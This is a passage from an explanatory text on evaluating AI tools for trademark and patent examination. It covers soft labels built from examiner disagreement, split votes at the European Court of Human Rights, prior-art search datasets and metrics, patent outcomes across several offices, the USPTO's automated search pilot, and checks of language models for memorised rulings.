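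Accuracy also has a ceiling. Suppose an evaluator picks one of the ten examiners at random and checks whether the system gave the same answer. If the system says "confusion" with probability *a*, it matches that examiner with probability

0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4*a*.

Suppose 70 per cent of examiners would find a likelihood of confusion, and an evaluator checks a system's answer against that of one examiner picked at random. A system that always outputs "confusion" matches 70 per cent of the time, and no system can do better unless it has information about which examiner the evaluator picked. A system that imitates the split by randomly outputting "confusion" 70 per cent of the time matches only 58 per cent of the time.

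The highest score to expect on a test set is the average share of labels that agree with the majority. If labels are unanimous for 800 pairs and split seven to three for the other 200, that ceiling is 94 per cent. A system that scores 93 per cent on that set has almost no room to improve. A score of 97 per cent probably means that the test labels were in the system's training data or that the score is partly due to luck.

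A soft label based on ten people is imprecise. If seven of ten examiners randomly sampled from a large office see confusion, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all its examiners who would see it runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take about 84 examiners. For most offices, averaging errors over many pairs makes more sense than seeking a precise figure for each pair.

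### Training on the whole split

The soft-label loss is the average of the ordinary losses for the ten examiners' answers. A forecast of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 for each of the seven examiners who said yes and 3.00 for each of the three who said no, which averages 0.93. Training on the 70 per cent label should therefore have much the same effect on the model as entering the pair ten times, once with each examiner's answer.

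Both of these simple methods beat more elaborate ones in most cases in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 ways of training on disagreement, using six datasets and two language models of different sizes. The methods they beat included some that gave more weight to annotators who usually agreed with the majority. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a preliminary observation that soft labels based on human answers lower a model's confidence on highly ambiguous images.

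Another approach is to predict each annotator's answer separately. Gordon and colleagues proposed this in *Jury Learning* (2022) for tasks such as identifying toxic comments. The developer specifies who sits on the jury and in what proportions, the model predicts each juror's answer, and the combined answer becomes the output. An office could use this method to predict how a panel of senior examiners, or one drawn from several law offices, would judge MORNDALE. The jury's composition is a policy choice, but one that others can see and dispute.

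*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to general-purpose AI, distinguishing systems that present the range of reasonable answers, systems that users can steer towards a particular viewpoint, and systems whose answers occur in the same proportions as in a given population. A soft label for trademark confusion is a small example of the third kind. The label still has to reflect the right population, because agreement among seven of ten examiners doesn't mean that seven of ten shoppers would agree.

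*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested these approaches side by side on four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. The 15 teams that submitted results could predict the full split of answers, each annotator's answer, or both. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in which a language model was shown a sample of each annotator's earlier answers and asked to predict new ones. Combining those answers gave competitive predictions of the full split. Trademark files would suit this method, since most examiners leave thousands of past decisions.

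Using language models as annotators is cheaper than hiring people, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) discusses earlier studies that found the resulting splits in labels only partly match human disagreement and vary by model. These splits are too uncertain a basis for the labels in a test set.

The organisers of the 2025 competition stopped using log loss because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. One drawback is that a perfect forecast scores 0.61 in the MORNDALE example but 0 on a unanimous pair. For their datasets without a rating scale, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between forecast and label for each answer. A forecast of 0.95 is 0.5 away from the 70–30 label (0.25 + 0.25), and a perfect forecast is always 0 away. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend a similar measure, soft accuracy, which is the overlap between the forecast and the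 label. The forecast of 0.95 would score 75 per cent.

These distance measures can favour the worse forecast when each file has only one label, as nearly all trademark files do. Suppose 1,000 similar applications each go to one examiner, and 700 are refused. A system that forecasts a refusal probability of 1.0 for all of them has an average Manhattan distance of 0.6 from the individual decisions, while a system that forecasts the correct 0.7 has a distance of 0.84. Log loss correctly ranks the second system higher. A developer should therefore use log loss with ordinary office decisions and keep the distance measures for pairs that a whole panel has labelled.

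### Judges who split their votes

When several judges decide a case, their votes form a soft label. The European Court of Human Rights publishes how its judges voted, and *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collects the votes for 17,604 pairs of a case and an article. The judges split on only about 7 per cent of the pairs, and most split votes in the court's seven-judge chambers had a single dissenter. Judges confer before they vote, so they probably disagreed more at first than their votes show.

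The team trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations from the facts and the articles invoked, and tested it on later cases. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, was 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous decisions and 53.7 on split ones. The test set had only 112 split decisions, but the gap is large. Among the split decisions, the model's difficulty with a case had no measurable relation to how evenly the judges divided (a correlation of −0.07). Larger current models may score better on both kinds of case.

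Training on the judges' votes only slightly reduced the average distance between the model's probabilities and the votes, from 26.2 to 25.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, and its F1 score on split decisions fell from 53.7 to 46.2. One likely reason is that 93 per cent of the soft labels were 0 or 1, so the votes added little to what the rulings showed. A developer of a trademark system would face the same problem if a panel spent most of its time on easy pairs.

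The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50 per cent. This improved calibration against the court's rulings, cutting the average error from 23.8 to 3.0 percentage points, but it moved the forecasts further from the judges' votes overall, from 26.2 to 36.6. The rescaled model's confidence better reflected how often it was wrong, so its forecasts were uncertain in many cases that the judges had decided unanimously.

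A forecast of 0.6 can therefore mean that the judges would disagree or that the model can't assess the case well. The roaster needs to know which, because a better model or a fuller description of his coffee would help only in the second case. A system can report both the probability of a refusal and the expected split among examiners, and a developer can test each number against its own set of labels.

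Xu and colleagues also looked for causes of the split votes. Judges divided slightly more evenly when the defending country ranked high for democracy. They also seemed to divide more when the applicant was vulnerable, a term the convention does not define. The published p-value for vulnerability is 0.006, but the test statistic of −1.89 corresponds to about 0.06, so the evidence for that result is weaker than the published value indicates.

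### Distinctiveness as a scale

People may also disagree because the labels are too coarse. If half the examiners call MORNVALE fanciful and half call it suggestive, they may see the name nearly the same way and differ only over where the boundary lies. *Label-Free Distinctiveness* (Xu and Ashley, 2025) replaces the five Abercrombie categories with a continuous score.

The 475 reference examples come from 95 marks that legal experts had classified for LegalBench, a collection of legal test tasks. GPT-4o kept each name and invented five new products for it, one for each category. For SALT, these included table salt substitutes as the generic use and cloud storage as the arbitrary one.

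Xu and Ashley then compared the references in pairs. When two references shared a name, the one in the higher category won automatically, which settled 987 comparisons. A language model judged another 200 comparisons between references with different names, to put all the references on one scale. The Bradley–Terry model described earlier turned these wins and losses into scores. Finally, a language model compared each real mark with the five references for its name. Xu and Ashley placed the mark midway between the highest-scoring reference it beat and the lowest-scoring one it lost to.

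The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the experts' categories, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. With 95 marks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. This was the best of four versions. It used GPT-5 to judge the comparisons and a chain of comparisons that linked all the names. The other three versions scored between 0.471 and 0.675, so the choice of judge and of comparisons mattered a great deal.

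The main weakness is that language models wrote the reference examples and also judged the comparisons, both between names and with real marks. No lawyer made any of the comparisons, and the experts' categories were used only to check the result. If the models share a mistaken idea of what makes a mark suggestive, it affects both the references and the judgments. GPT-4o made one clear mistake when it offered SALT for energy drinks as a fanciful mark, although "salt" is not an invented word. Xu and Ashley acknowledge this problem and plan to use invented words in future.

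The scale is also less continuous than it appears. References in the same category received almost identical scores, so a real mark with a consistent record of wins and losses can land near only six points: below all five references, in one of the four gaps between them, or above them all. The scores also don't translate into accurate probabilities. The average generic reference scored −0.39 and the average fanciful one 0.33. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the fanciful mark a 67 per cent chance of being the more distinctive, but the fanciful reference won every comparison with a generic reference of the same name.

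Having people compare the marks could fix much of this. If seven out of ten lawyers thought one mark was more distinctive than another, the model would put the two marks' scores ln(0.7/0.3) apart, or about 0.85, so the gap would reflect how divided the lawyers were. The work is manageable, since three lawyers could each compare all 95 marks with their references in a total of 1,425 judgments. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to assess legal work, collected 1,530 pairwise judgments from 51 lawyers.

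### One ruling from a divided forecast

Soft labels can be used even though an office has to register MORNDALE or refuse it, and a court has to rule for one side. The forecast should preserve the split in opinion, and the office can then reach a decision by applying a threshold that reflects how serious each kind of error is. If the office uses its panel's split to estimate the probability of confusion, it should ask the examiners only about confusion and account for the rule on reasonable doubt in the threshold.

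Developers have to test a system's probabilities and its decisions separately. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that soft-label scores measure how well the probabilities match the human split, not how good the decisions are. Suppose 52 per cent of examiners see confusion and the threshold for finding confusion is 0.5. A forecast of 0.49 is only three points off, but it falls below the threshold and so reverses the decision that the examiners' split would give. A forecast of 0.90 leaves that decision unchanged despite being 38 points off.

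The split among examiners also differs from the chance of a particular ruling. If each member of a panel of three independently has a 70 per cent chance of finding confusion likely, a majority will do so 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If the office instead refuses every application for which the forecast is above 0.5, the roaster's chance of refusal rises to nearly 100 per cent, though the examiners are as divided as before. A forecasting tool trained on the office's earlier decisions would then predict its rulings poorly.

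The roaster is entitled to a decision based on legal reasons, and a count of examiners is not a legal reason. The decision should therefore rest on the marks, the goods and the buyers, but disagreement among examiners can still affect how the office explains it. Xu and colleagues (2025) note that courts issue one binding ruling while publishing the dissents, and they suggest that AI systems likewise preserve disagreement in their reasoning. A drafting tool could draft a refusal of MORNDALE that also sets out the best argument for registering it.

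This would give losing applicants material for an appeal. The split-vote researchers similarly worry that applicants could exploit patterns of uncertainty in a court's decisions, but add that the court could use the same patterns to check its own consistency. More appeals in close cases seem an acceptable downside, since a second decision-maker is most likely to find a mistake in those cases.

What the office does before deciding should also depend on why the examiners disagree. If they disagree because the application doesn't say who buys the coffee, the office should ask the roaster. If they have all the facts and still disagree about how much a one-letter difference between the marks matters, more questions will only delay the decision.

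## Applying the same steps to prior-art search

Patent examiners' judgments are as contestable as those about MORNDALE, but examiners leave a more detailed record. They name the earlier documents they relied on, often down to the paragraph, and several offices often examine the same invention. As with trademarks, a search tool and a tool that drafts decisions need different targets. The drafting target is more complicated in patent law because examiners must answer two different questions about the same documents.

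### Novelty and obviousness

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The application ends with numbered claims, each a single sentence that defines what the owner would control. Suppose the coffee roaster applies for a patent with this claim: "A coffee bag comprising a one-way valve, a resealable zip, and a strip that changes colour when oxygen enters the bag." The examiner finds two earlier documents.

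| Element of the claim | Document 1, on a coffee bag | Document 2, on a meat tray |
|---|---|---|
| Bag for coffee | Yes | No |
| One-way valve | Yes | No |
| Resealable zip | Yes | No |
| Colour-changing strip | No | Yes |

A claim lacks novelty only if one earlier document discloses every element. Neither column contains four yeses, so the bag is new. This test is close to a checklist, although filling in a box can take judgment. If Document 1 mentioned a "freshness indicator" without describing it, two examiners might disagree about whether it disclosed a colour-changing strip.

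A claim is obvious if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what was already known. The two documents together contain every element, so the examiner has to decide whether a packaging engineer would have had a reason to combine them. One examiner might find a reason, because oxygen spoils both meat and coffee and the strip already exists. Another might not, because fresh coffee gives off gas and an engineer would have doubted that a strip made for a sealed tray would work. They agree about what the documents contain but disagree about obviousness, just as two trademark examiners can agree that one letter has changed and still disagree about the likelihood of confusion.

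In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) looked for where examiners diverge. They had a language model review the same 100 cases from the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board under each of 14 examiner profiles, which varied in strictness and four other traits. Disagreement about obviousness reached 71 per cent of its possible maximum, compared with 37 per cent for the rules on describing and claiming an invention clearly.

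That is consistent with the law, but the experiment is better evidence of how a model follows instructions than of how real examiners differ. Its design produced some of the result, because one of the five traits was how much evidence an examiner needs before combining documents, which directly affects obviousness. The simulated examiners also barely distinguished good rejections from bad ones, favouring the applicant 43.4 per cent of the time when the appeal board had reversed the real examiner's rejection and 38.7 per cent of the time when it had upheld the rejection.

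### Citations in a European search report

An examiner at the European Patent Office (EPO) marks each document in her search report with a letter. X means that the document by itself defeats a claim's novelty or its inventive step, the European term for non-obviousness. Y means that it defeats the inventive step when combined with another document. A means that it is only background. For the roaster's claim, both documents would be Y. If he deleted the strip from the claim, Document 1 would become X.

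The letter therefore describes a document in relation to a claim. In an example from *Relationship between documents and claims*, part of the EPO's examination guidelines, one document is X for claim 1, Y for claims 2 to 5 and A for claims 6 to 10. A dataset that stored a single X for that document would be wrong for nine of the ten claims.

Risch, Hewel and colleagues (2020) used these reports to build *PatentMatch*, an early large dataset of 6,259,703 pairs, each matching a claim with a paragraph that an examiner had cited. A paragraph from an X document counted as destroying novelty, and a paragraph from an A document counted as harmless. They left out Y documents. They then trained BERT, an early language model, to tell the two types of paragraph apart. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. BERT was right 54 per cent of the time on a balanced version of the data, and 52 per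 cent on a smaller version with exactly one paragraph of each type per claim.

Risch and colleagues put this down to the difficulty of patent language, but the labels probably also contributed. Some X documents defeat only the inventive step, so the label "destroys novelty" is wrong for them. An examiner also marks a document X because of everything she cites from it, while each training pair contains only one paragraph. If Document 1 disclosed the whole bag, its paragraph about the valve would be labelled as destroying novelty even though it never mentions a zip or a strip. An almost identical paragraph in an A document would be labelled harmless, and nobody could tell the two apart by reading them. *ClaimCompare* (2024) likewise blames the dataset's short excerpts, which lack the context of the full patent.

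The length of the cited text can also hint at a citation's category. In the search reports used in *Comparing Complex Concepts with Transformers* (2024), 30 per cent of A citations pointed to fewer than 3,000 characters of text, compared with 19 per cent of X citations. A system could gain a small advantage by guessing A whenever the passage was short.

Better labels come from the search opinion, a separate document in which the European examiner explains her objections. When a claim lacks novelty, she often cites the passage that discloses each of its elements. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) found in *Is It Novel and Why?* that only 19 per cent of the passages cited in search reports also appeared in the opinions. In the reports, examiners had often combined citations for several claims, or written "paragraphs 10–20" when they meant only some of them. But the better labels are scarcer,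 and the team obtained 3,658 usable claims from about 65,000 granted applications with an opinion.

In the United States, a developer can take citations from examiners' office actions. Higham, Kotula and colleagues (2026) extracted about 850,000 of them. These citations show the examination in more detail than the list of references on a patent's front page.

### Tests on novelty and obviousness

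*PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) splits the US examiner's work into three tasks, using records from 8,143 applications. It tests 12 language models and then trains three small ones on the data.

| Task | Test examples | Random guessing | Best model without training on the data | Best model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the cited documents from eight candidates | 2,896 | 5.6 | 77.3 | 82.9 |
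| Pick the cited paragraph from five candidates | 3,402 | 27.1 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Decide whether the claim was rejected as not novel, rejected as obvious, or allowed | 2,884 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 51.7 |

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of current ability. The design of the third task still matters because a novelty rejection relies on one document, while an obviousness rejection can rely on several. A model shown two cited documents could therefore rule out a novelty rejection without reading either. The "allowed" label also has the same weakness as approvals in trademark files, which is that examiners seldom explain why they accepted a claim.

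Even establishing what an examiner had decided was difficult. Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the decisions from rejection letters. For 100 applications, seven patent professionals checked whether the extracted data matched the letters, but not whether the examiner was right. They found errors in 7.5 per cent of the claims, nearly all about the legal ground for rejection. The reviewers disagreed with one another on 32.6 per cent of the claims, partly because the letters were ambiguous.

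Knappich and colleagues tested their own dataset, in which half the claims were original versions that an examiner had rejected for lack of novelty and half were versions that the patent office later granted. Each claim came with the closest earlier document. The best language model judged novelty correctly 70.7 per cent of the time, while a BERT classifier given the claim without the earlier document scored 75.2 per cent.

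Novelty is a comparison with prior art, so the classifier cannot have been judging it. It had apparently learned what amended claims look like. Applicants add limits to overcome a rejection, and words such as "wherein" and "characterized" are signs of those additions. The shortcut still worked after the team had matched the two groups for length and removed the reference numbers that applicants often add later. The language model seems to have relied on it much less, since it scored 67.5 per cent on 278 claims that the classifier had got wrong. In *PANORAMA*, a simple model that saw only the claims also beat most of the language models tested without training.

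Any developer can repeat this check by removing the evidence, such as the earlier mark in a trademark case, and running the test again. If the system still predicts the ruling well, it is using something other than the similarity of the two marks. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), which covers about 18,000 US patent appeals, addresses a different leak by splitting up the opinions so that the input does not contain the answer.

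Knappich and colleagues also tried having the model examine each element separately, as the legal test suggests. The largest model's F1 score for finding the new elements rose from 44.7 to 59.7, but its accuracy on whole claims fell from 69.1 to 63.3 per cent. Small errors can add up under this method, because wrongly judging one element to be new makes the whole claim look new. The average claim in the data had about six elements. If a model judges each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recognise that a document discloses all six only 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). A smaller model did call 88.5 per cent of claims novel when it worked this way, but the largest erred in the other direction and called only 30.2 per cent novel.

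*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing the examiner's office action for 480 US applications. Without any earlier documents, the best model matched the real examiner's decision 51.4 per cent of the time. When the models received the references from the actual examination, the best score was 50.0 per cent. The models were mostly small, but the result suggests that they made little use of the documents in reaching a decision.

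### Relevant documents that nobody cited

To refuse a claim, an examiner needs only one document that discloses all of it. Once she has found one, she has little reason to look for another, so an equally damaging document may go uncited. Risch and colleagues note that a search report usually lists only a few documents, perhaps five. Treating every uncited document as irrelevant is the same mistake as treating every uncited trademark as harmless, but it is a larger mistake here because the examiner is entitled to stop early.

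The usual scores for a search tool are precision, the share of its results that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that it returns. Suppose an examiner cites three documents against the roaster's claim. A tool returns ten, including two of the three. A second examiner reads the tool's results and finds that four of the other eight are also relevant. Together, the examiners have now identified seven relevant documents, and the tool returned six of them.

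| | Examiner's list | Joint list |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 3 | 7 |
| Relevant documents among the tool's ten | 2 | 6 |
| Precision | 2/10 = 20% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Recall | 2/3 = 67% | 6/7 = 86% |

The tool's output is the same in both columns. Only three documents count as relevant on the examiner's list, so no tool that returns ten can score above 30 per cent for precision.

The recall of 86 per cent is probably too high, though, because the second examiner read only the documents the tool had found. She could identify more relevant documents among them, but none that the tool had missed. If a separate search turned up three more relevant documents, recall would fall to 60 per cent (6/10). The joint list would also be unfair to a rival tool, because nobody had assessed the documents that only the rival found. A fairer evaluation would combine the results of several tools and a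 manual search, hide the source of each document, and have the second examiner judge them all.

*PANORAMA* partly addresses this problem by separating documents cited against the claim in question from those cited only against other claims in the same application. *Automating the search for a patent's prior art* (2019) describes a more direct check. Its dataset had about 2.5 million pairs of patents labelled "cited" or "random". To learn which citations mattered and whether search reports had missed important documents, a patent attorney relabelled 450 pairs as relevant or irrelevant.

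Even with perfect relevance labels, precision and recall would be incomplete measures, because both count every relevant document equally. If one of the examiner's three documents is an X and the other two are background, a tool that finds only the background has a recall of 67 per cent but misses the document that defeats the claim. For novelty, a better measure is how often a tool finds at least one document that discloses every element of the claim. For obviousness, the tool has to find a combination of documents that would support a rejection.

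How researchers build a test can matter as much as the search method. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, 2026) argues that reported gains in patent search often reflect the test's design rather than real improvement for patent professionals.

### Searching a million documents

Choosing from eight documents is much easier than finding them. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team behind *PatRe*, describes a more realistic test with 1,000 US applications and a collection of about 1,012,000 patents and 52,000 scientific papers. AI agents, models that choose and carry out a series of steps, wrote their own queries, opened the documents that looked useful and drafted an office action. The team then measured how many of the examiner's citations remained after each stage.

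| System | Returned by a search | Opened | Used in the office action | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training on searches | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 82.9% |

Examiners cited about three documents per application, so the best agent by citations used typically used one of them. Qwen3.6-27B matched the examiners' decisions most often but used fewer than a fifth of their citations. As with trademark appeals, decision accuracy means little unless the reader knows what share of applications examiners reject. A correct rejection based on the wrong document also gives the applicant nothing useful to answer.

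The recall figures may understate how well the agents did, because no second examiner assessed the uncited documents they chose, so an excellent substitute counted as a miss. For finding candidates, an agent's repeated searches had no clear advantage over one good ranking. On the same collection, PatEmbed-Large, a program that ranks patents by similarity of meaning, placed 46.0 per cent of the cited patents in its top 100. Claude Opus 5 reached 45.7 per cent with the same allowance of 100 documents, although its search tools were weaker than PatEmbed-Large.

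The last row of the table shows that training data need not come from examiners' citations. Wang and colleagues had a larger model carry out 10,000 searches and kept about 3,000, using criteria such as whether the model opened the documents it found, changed its queries in response, and supported its conclusions with what it had read. Selecting searches this way left the examiners' citations free for testing. Training on the selected searches raised the small model's use of the examiner's citations from 12.0 to 18.2 per cent, while training on 3,000 searches picked at random had almost no effect.

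### The same invention at five patent offices

Trademark researchers have rarely been able to see two examiners decide the same file. Patent researchers can come close, because inventors often apply for the same patent in several countries. De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder*, studied 408,133 inventions from applications filed between 2000 and 2006. At least two of the European, US, Japanese, Korean and Chinese patent offices had examined each invention.

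The offices reached different results on 31.3 per cent of the inventions. The share rose with the number of offices, from 28 per cent for inventions examined by two to 39 per cent for those examined by all five. Grant rates ranged from 72 per cent in Japan to 96 per cent in China, with the US at 91 per cent.

To separate differences in policy from mistakes, the researchers assumed that each invention has one level of merit, *c*, and that each office has its own standard, *s*. An office grants the patent when

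*c* + *e* > *s*,

where *e* is a random element that covers the individual examiner's judgment. The full model also adjusts for such things as whether the applicant is local and how many claims the application has. The fitted standards were lowest in China, followed by the US, Korea, Europe and Japan. Suppose the US grants the roaster's patent and Japan refuses it. Both may have applied their own standards correctly. If Japan grants it and the US refuses, a mistake is more likely, because an invention that meets the stricter standard should also meet the looser one.

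On this basis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the inconsistent results to different standards and one-third to mistakes. They estimated that 19.2 per cent of the US patents in the study had met the US standard but failed a stricter one elsewhere, while only 1.2 per cent had failed the US standard itself. In Japan, where the standard is higher and so harder to meet, 9.5 per cent of patents fell short of it.

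The model detects mistakes only through disagreement between offices, so it would find no error if every office overlooked the same document. It also cannot distinguish an examiner who judged the evidence differently from one who never found it. Some "refusals" were European applications that applicants withdrew after a negative search report, without a formal refusal. The results are also old, and applicants filed all of these applications before the Supreme Court reshaped the US law of obviousness in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007).

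The method is still useful for making labels. A developer who pools decisions from several offices should record which office made each one and let the model learn a separate standard for each office, much as it can learn a trademark examiner's strictness. Otherwise, a US grant and a Japanese refusal would look like contradictory answers to the same question, and averaging them would produce a standard that no office applies.

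### The US patent office's automated search

The USPTO announced AI functions for its examiners' search software in November 2022. In October 2025 it began a pilot that gives applicants the results of an AI search before an examiner starts work. According to the USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program*, the tool uses an application's technical classification, description, claims and abstract to search for similar content in US and foreign patent documents, then sends the applicant up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The roaster could ignore the list, narrow his claim, delay the examination, or abandon the application and recover some of his fees.

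The USPTO had planned to accept at least 1,600 applications into its AI-driven prior-art search pilot. The patent lawyer Werber (2026) reports in *USPTO extends AI driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* that the office had received only 169 petitions and granted 76 by 16 April 2026. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) gives the same counts and attributes them to the office's web page. The office waived the fee for petitions filed from 23 March. In its April notice, the USPTO (2026) extended the deadline to 1 June and gave a target of at least 3,200 applications. The pilot has since closed.

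The office trained the tool partly on citations and partly on people's ratings of how similar documents are. It left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias. The ratings may help the tool find relevant documents that nobody cited, but two documents can be similar without either one defeating the other's claims. The meat tray matters to the roaster's application because of one strip, and a search for documents that resemble a coffee bag could easily rank the tray below dozens of coffee bags.

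The office said it would study how the early results affected applicants' behaviour, whether it could expand the service, and how useful participants found it. Measuring the quality of the search would be harder because examiners have to consider the listed documents, so some of their later citations may come from the tool. If the office counted those citations as independent confirmation, it would be crediting the tool for influencing the examiner.

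An uncited document from the list is also not a reliable negative label. The examiner only has to consider it as she would other documents in the office's search files, and she doesn't have to record it unless she relies on it in a rejection. To get better evidence, the office could have examiners finish their own search on a random sample of applications before they open the tool's list. A second examiner could then judge both sets of documents without knowing which came from the tool.

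## Testing language models that apply the standard

A language model asked whether MORNDALE is too close to MORNVALE returns an answer and reasons for it, whereas a patent search tool returns documents that an examiner can read for herself. The model's answer and reasons can look convincing even if it relied on the wrong facts or remembered a published ruling. To detect these problems, a developer has to vary the case and check how the answer changes. The public test sets for trademark law don't vary cases in this way.

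### What the public test sets measure

LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks from 2023, includes 100 examples on distinctiveness. Each pairs a mark with a product and has one of the five Abercrombie categories as its label. According to Xu and Ashley, who used these marks to test their continuous scale, legal experts curated the examples from textbook-style exercises. In one, the mark SALT for packages of sodium chloride is plainly generic.

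Textbook exercises usually have a settled answer, so a high score shows that a model knows the categories. It is little evidence of how the model handles marks on the border between two categories, and no evidence of how it judges likelihood of confusion, because no example involves a second mark. The set is also small. Five examples go in the prompt, and a score of 90 per cent on the other 95 has a margin of error of about 6 points. The answers have been public since 2023, so newer models' training data may include them. Nobody appears to have published a separate score on these examples for a 2026 model.

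Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TMID*, built a larger dataset of 17,365 pairs from Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. Each pair consists of a merchant's registration details and a protected trademark. In one pair, the merchant registered as "Pande delivery center", which swaps two Chinese characters in the protected name "Depan delivery". Alipay's filter had flagged these pairs as high-risk out of more than two million. Two annotators with amateur legal knowledge labelled each pair, and a legal expert chose between their answers when they differed.

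A TMID label therefore records whether people working for the platform saw a risk of breaking Chinese trademark law. No court or trademark office ruled on the pairs. The annotators agreed 89.6 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the pairs were labelled as infringing. If each annotator flagged pairs at roughly that rate, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.6.

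The published scores are out of date, but newer ones don't seem to exist. GPT-3.5, without training on the data, had an F1 score of 35.5, and ChatGLM, a Chinese model trained on it, reached 63.6. In one experiment, experts wrote out their reasoning for 192 registrations, and GPT-3.5's F1 score rose to 95.7 when it received the first third of each explanation. Always answering "infringes" would score about 84 on those registrations, since 139 of them did infringe. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the expert's first step already states that the two names are similar. An evaluator who leaves part of a Board opinion in the input could get the same misleading improvement.

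### A letter X and a stick figure

The dispute between Fuente and Vaporous is a good worked example because a single factor decided it. Fuente, which sells premium cigars, owns the plain-text mark X for cigars, ashtrays, cigar cutters and lighters. In 2020 Vaporous applied to register a mark for vaporizers consisting of two crossed diagonal lines with a shaded circle above them. Fuente opposed the application. The Board dismissed the opposition in December 2023, and the Federal Circuit affirmed on 8 April 2026.

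Most of the factors that mattered favoured Fuente. The Board found that vapes and cigars were related and reached some of the same buyers through overlapping channels. It treated the strength of Fuente's mark as neutral, because X was an arbitrary name for cigars but Fuente had mostly used it inside longer names such as RISING X. Only the comparison of the marks went against Fuente. The Board thought buyers would see a stick figure, with the circle as its head, which has no pronunciation. It considered that this difference outweighed all the other factors.

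The Federal Circuit agreed with that weighing. But it held only that substantial evidence supported the Board's finding on how buyers would see the figure, and it declined to reweigh the evidence. The parties had agreed on a description that called the figure both an abstract stick figure and a "wide stylized letter 'X'" with a circle. In The TTABlog's *CAFC Affirms TTAB* (2026), John Welch called the decision "dubiously precedential" because it depended so heavily on the facts.

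"No confusion" is thus the correct label for the outcome, but a model's estimate of a 0.3 probability of confusion would not be absurd. An evaluator can learn more by altering the case than by checking one answer to it.

### Rulings the model has not seen

A good first test uses disputes that tribunals decided after the model's training data ends. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) did this for the US Supreme Court. In it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, after all four models had come out. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but conventional measures overstated their performance.

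If a model was trained on text up to mid-2025, its training data cannot include the April 2026 opinion in *Fuente*, but it may well include the Board's 2023 decision, which had the same outcome. A forecasting test should therefore go by the date of the first decision in a dispute, not the latest. This makes *Fuente* unsuitable for testing whether a current model can forecast, although it still works for the altered versions described below.

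Memorising rulings can also lower a model's score. In July 2025, the Federal Circuit reversed the Board's ruling that KIST and SUNKIST were not likely to be confused. A model that had memorised the Board's ruling would wrongly answer "no confusion".

Few unseen cases are available for testing. Reichert's collection averages about 160 Board decisions a year, so a model whose training ended a year ago could be tested on about that many. An accuracy of 80 per cent on 160 cases has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

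Evaluators can also test directly whether a model has memorized the material. Before using GPT-5 in an experiment based on Kansas law, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, asked it to continue the opening of a Kansas Supreme Court ruling and then to fill in missing words. It failed both tests. It also could not name the study their materials came from. These results suggest that GPT-5 had not memorized the material but don't rule it out, because a model may have learned who won without being able to recite the opinion.

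A simpler check for memorization is to give the model only the names of the parties in 100 older disputes and ask who won. If it is right much more often than a program that always picks the side, plaintiff or defendant, that wins more often, it has memorized rulings. Another warning sign is a sharp drop in accuracy on disputes decided after the training cut-off, if they are otherwise similar to the earlier ones.

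### The record without the opinion

Next, the model should receive the same materials the Board had, including the application, the earlier registrations, the evidence and both sides' briefs. It should not receive the Board's opinion or anything written about the decision. Reichert's model needed the opinion only because its task was to code it.

The hard part of testing a model on *Fuente* is supplying the mark. A plain-text copy of the Federal Circuit's opinion has a gap wherever the judges printed the figure, so a program that handles only text would miss the main evidence. Describing the mark in words could bias the test, since "stick figure" reveals the Board's answer and "X with a dot" favors the opposite one. The model should therefore receive the image. The parties' agreed description can stay in the file because the Board had it too.

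If the opinion has leaked into the input, the model may cite findings that aren't in the briefs or the evidence, such as the Board's estimate that the circle makes up about a fifth of the figure. The score will also fall when the evaluator removes the leaked text. An incomplete record is harder to spot. A model that wasn't given Fuente's advertising might call X a strong mark, and an evaluator could wrongly attribute that to poor legal reasoning.

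### Rewording the question and swapping the order

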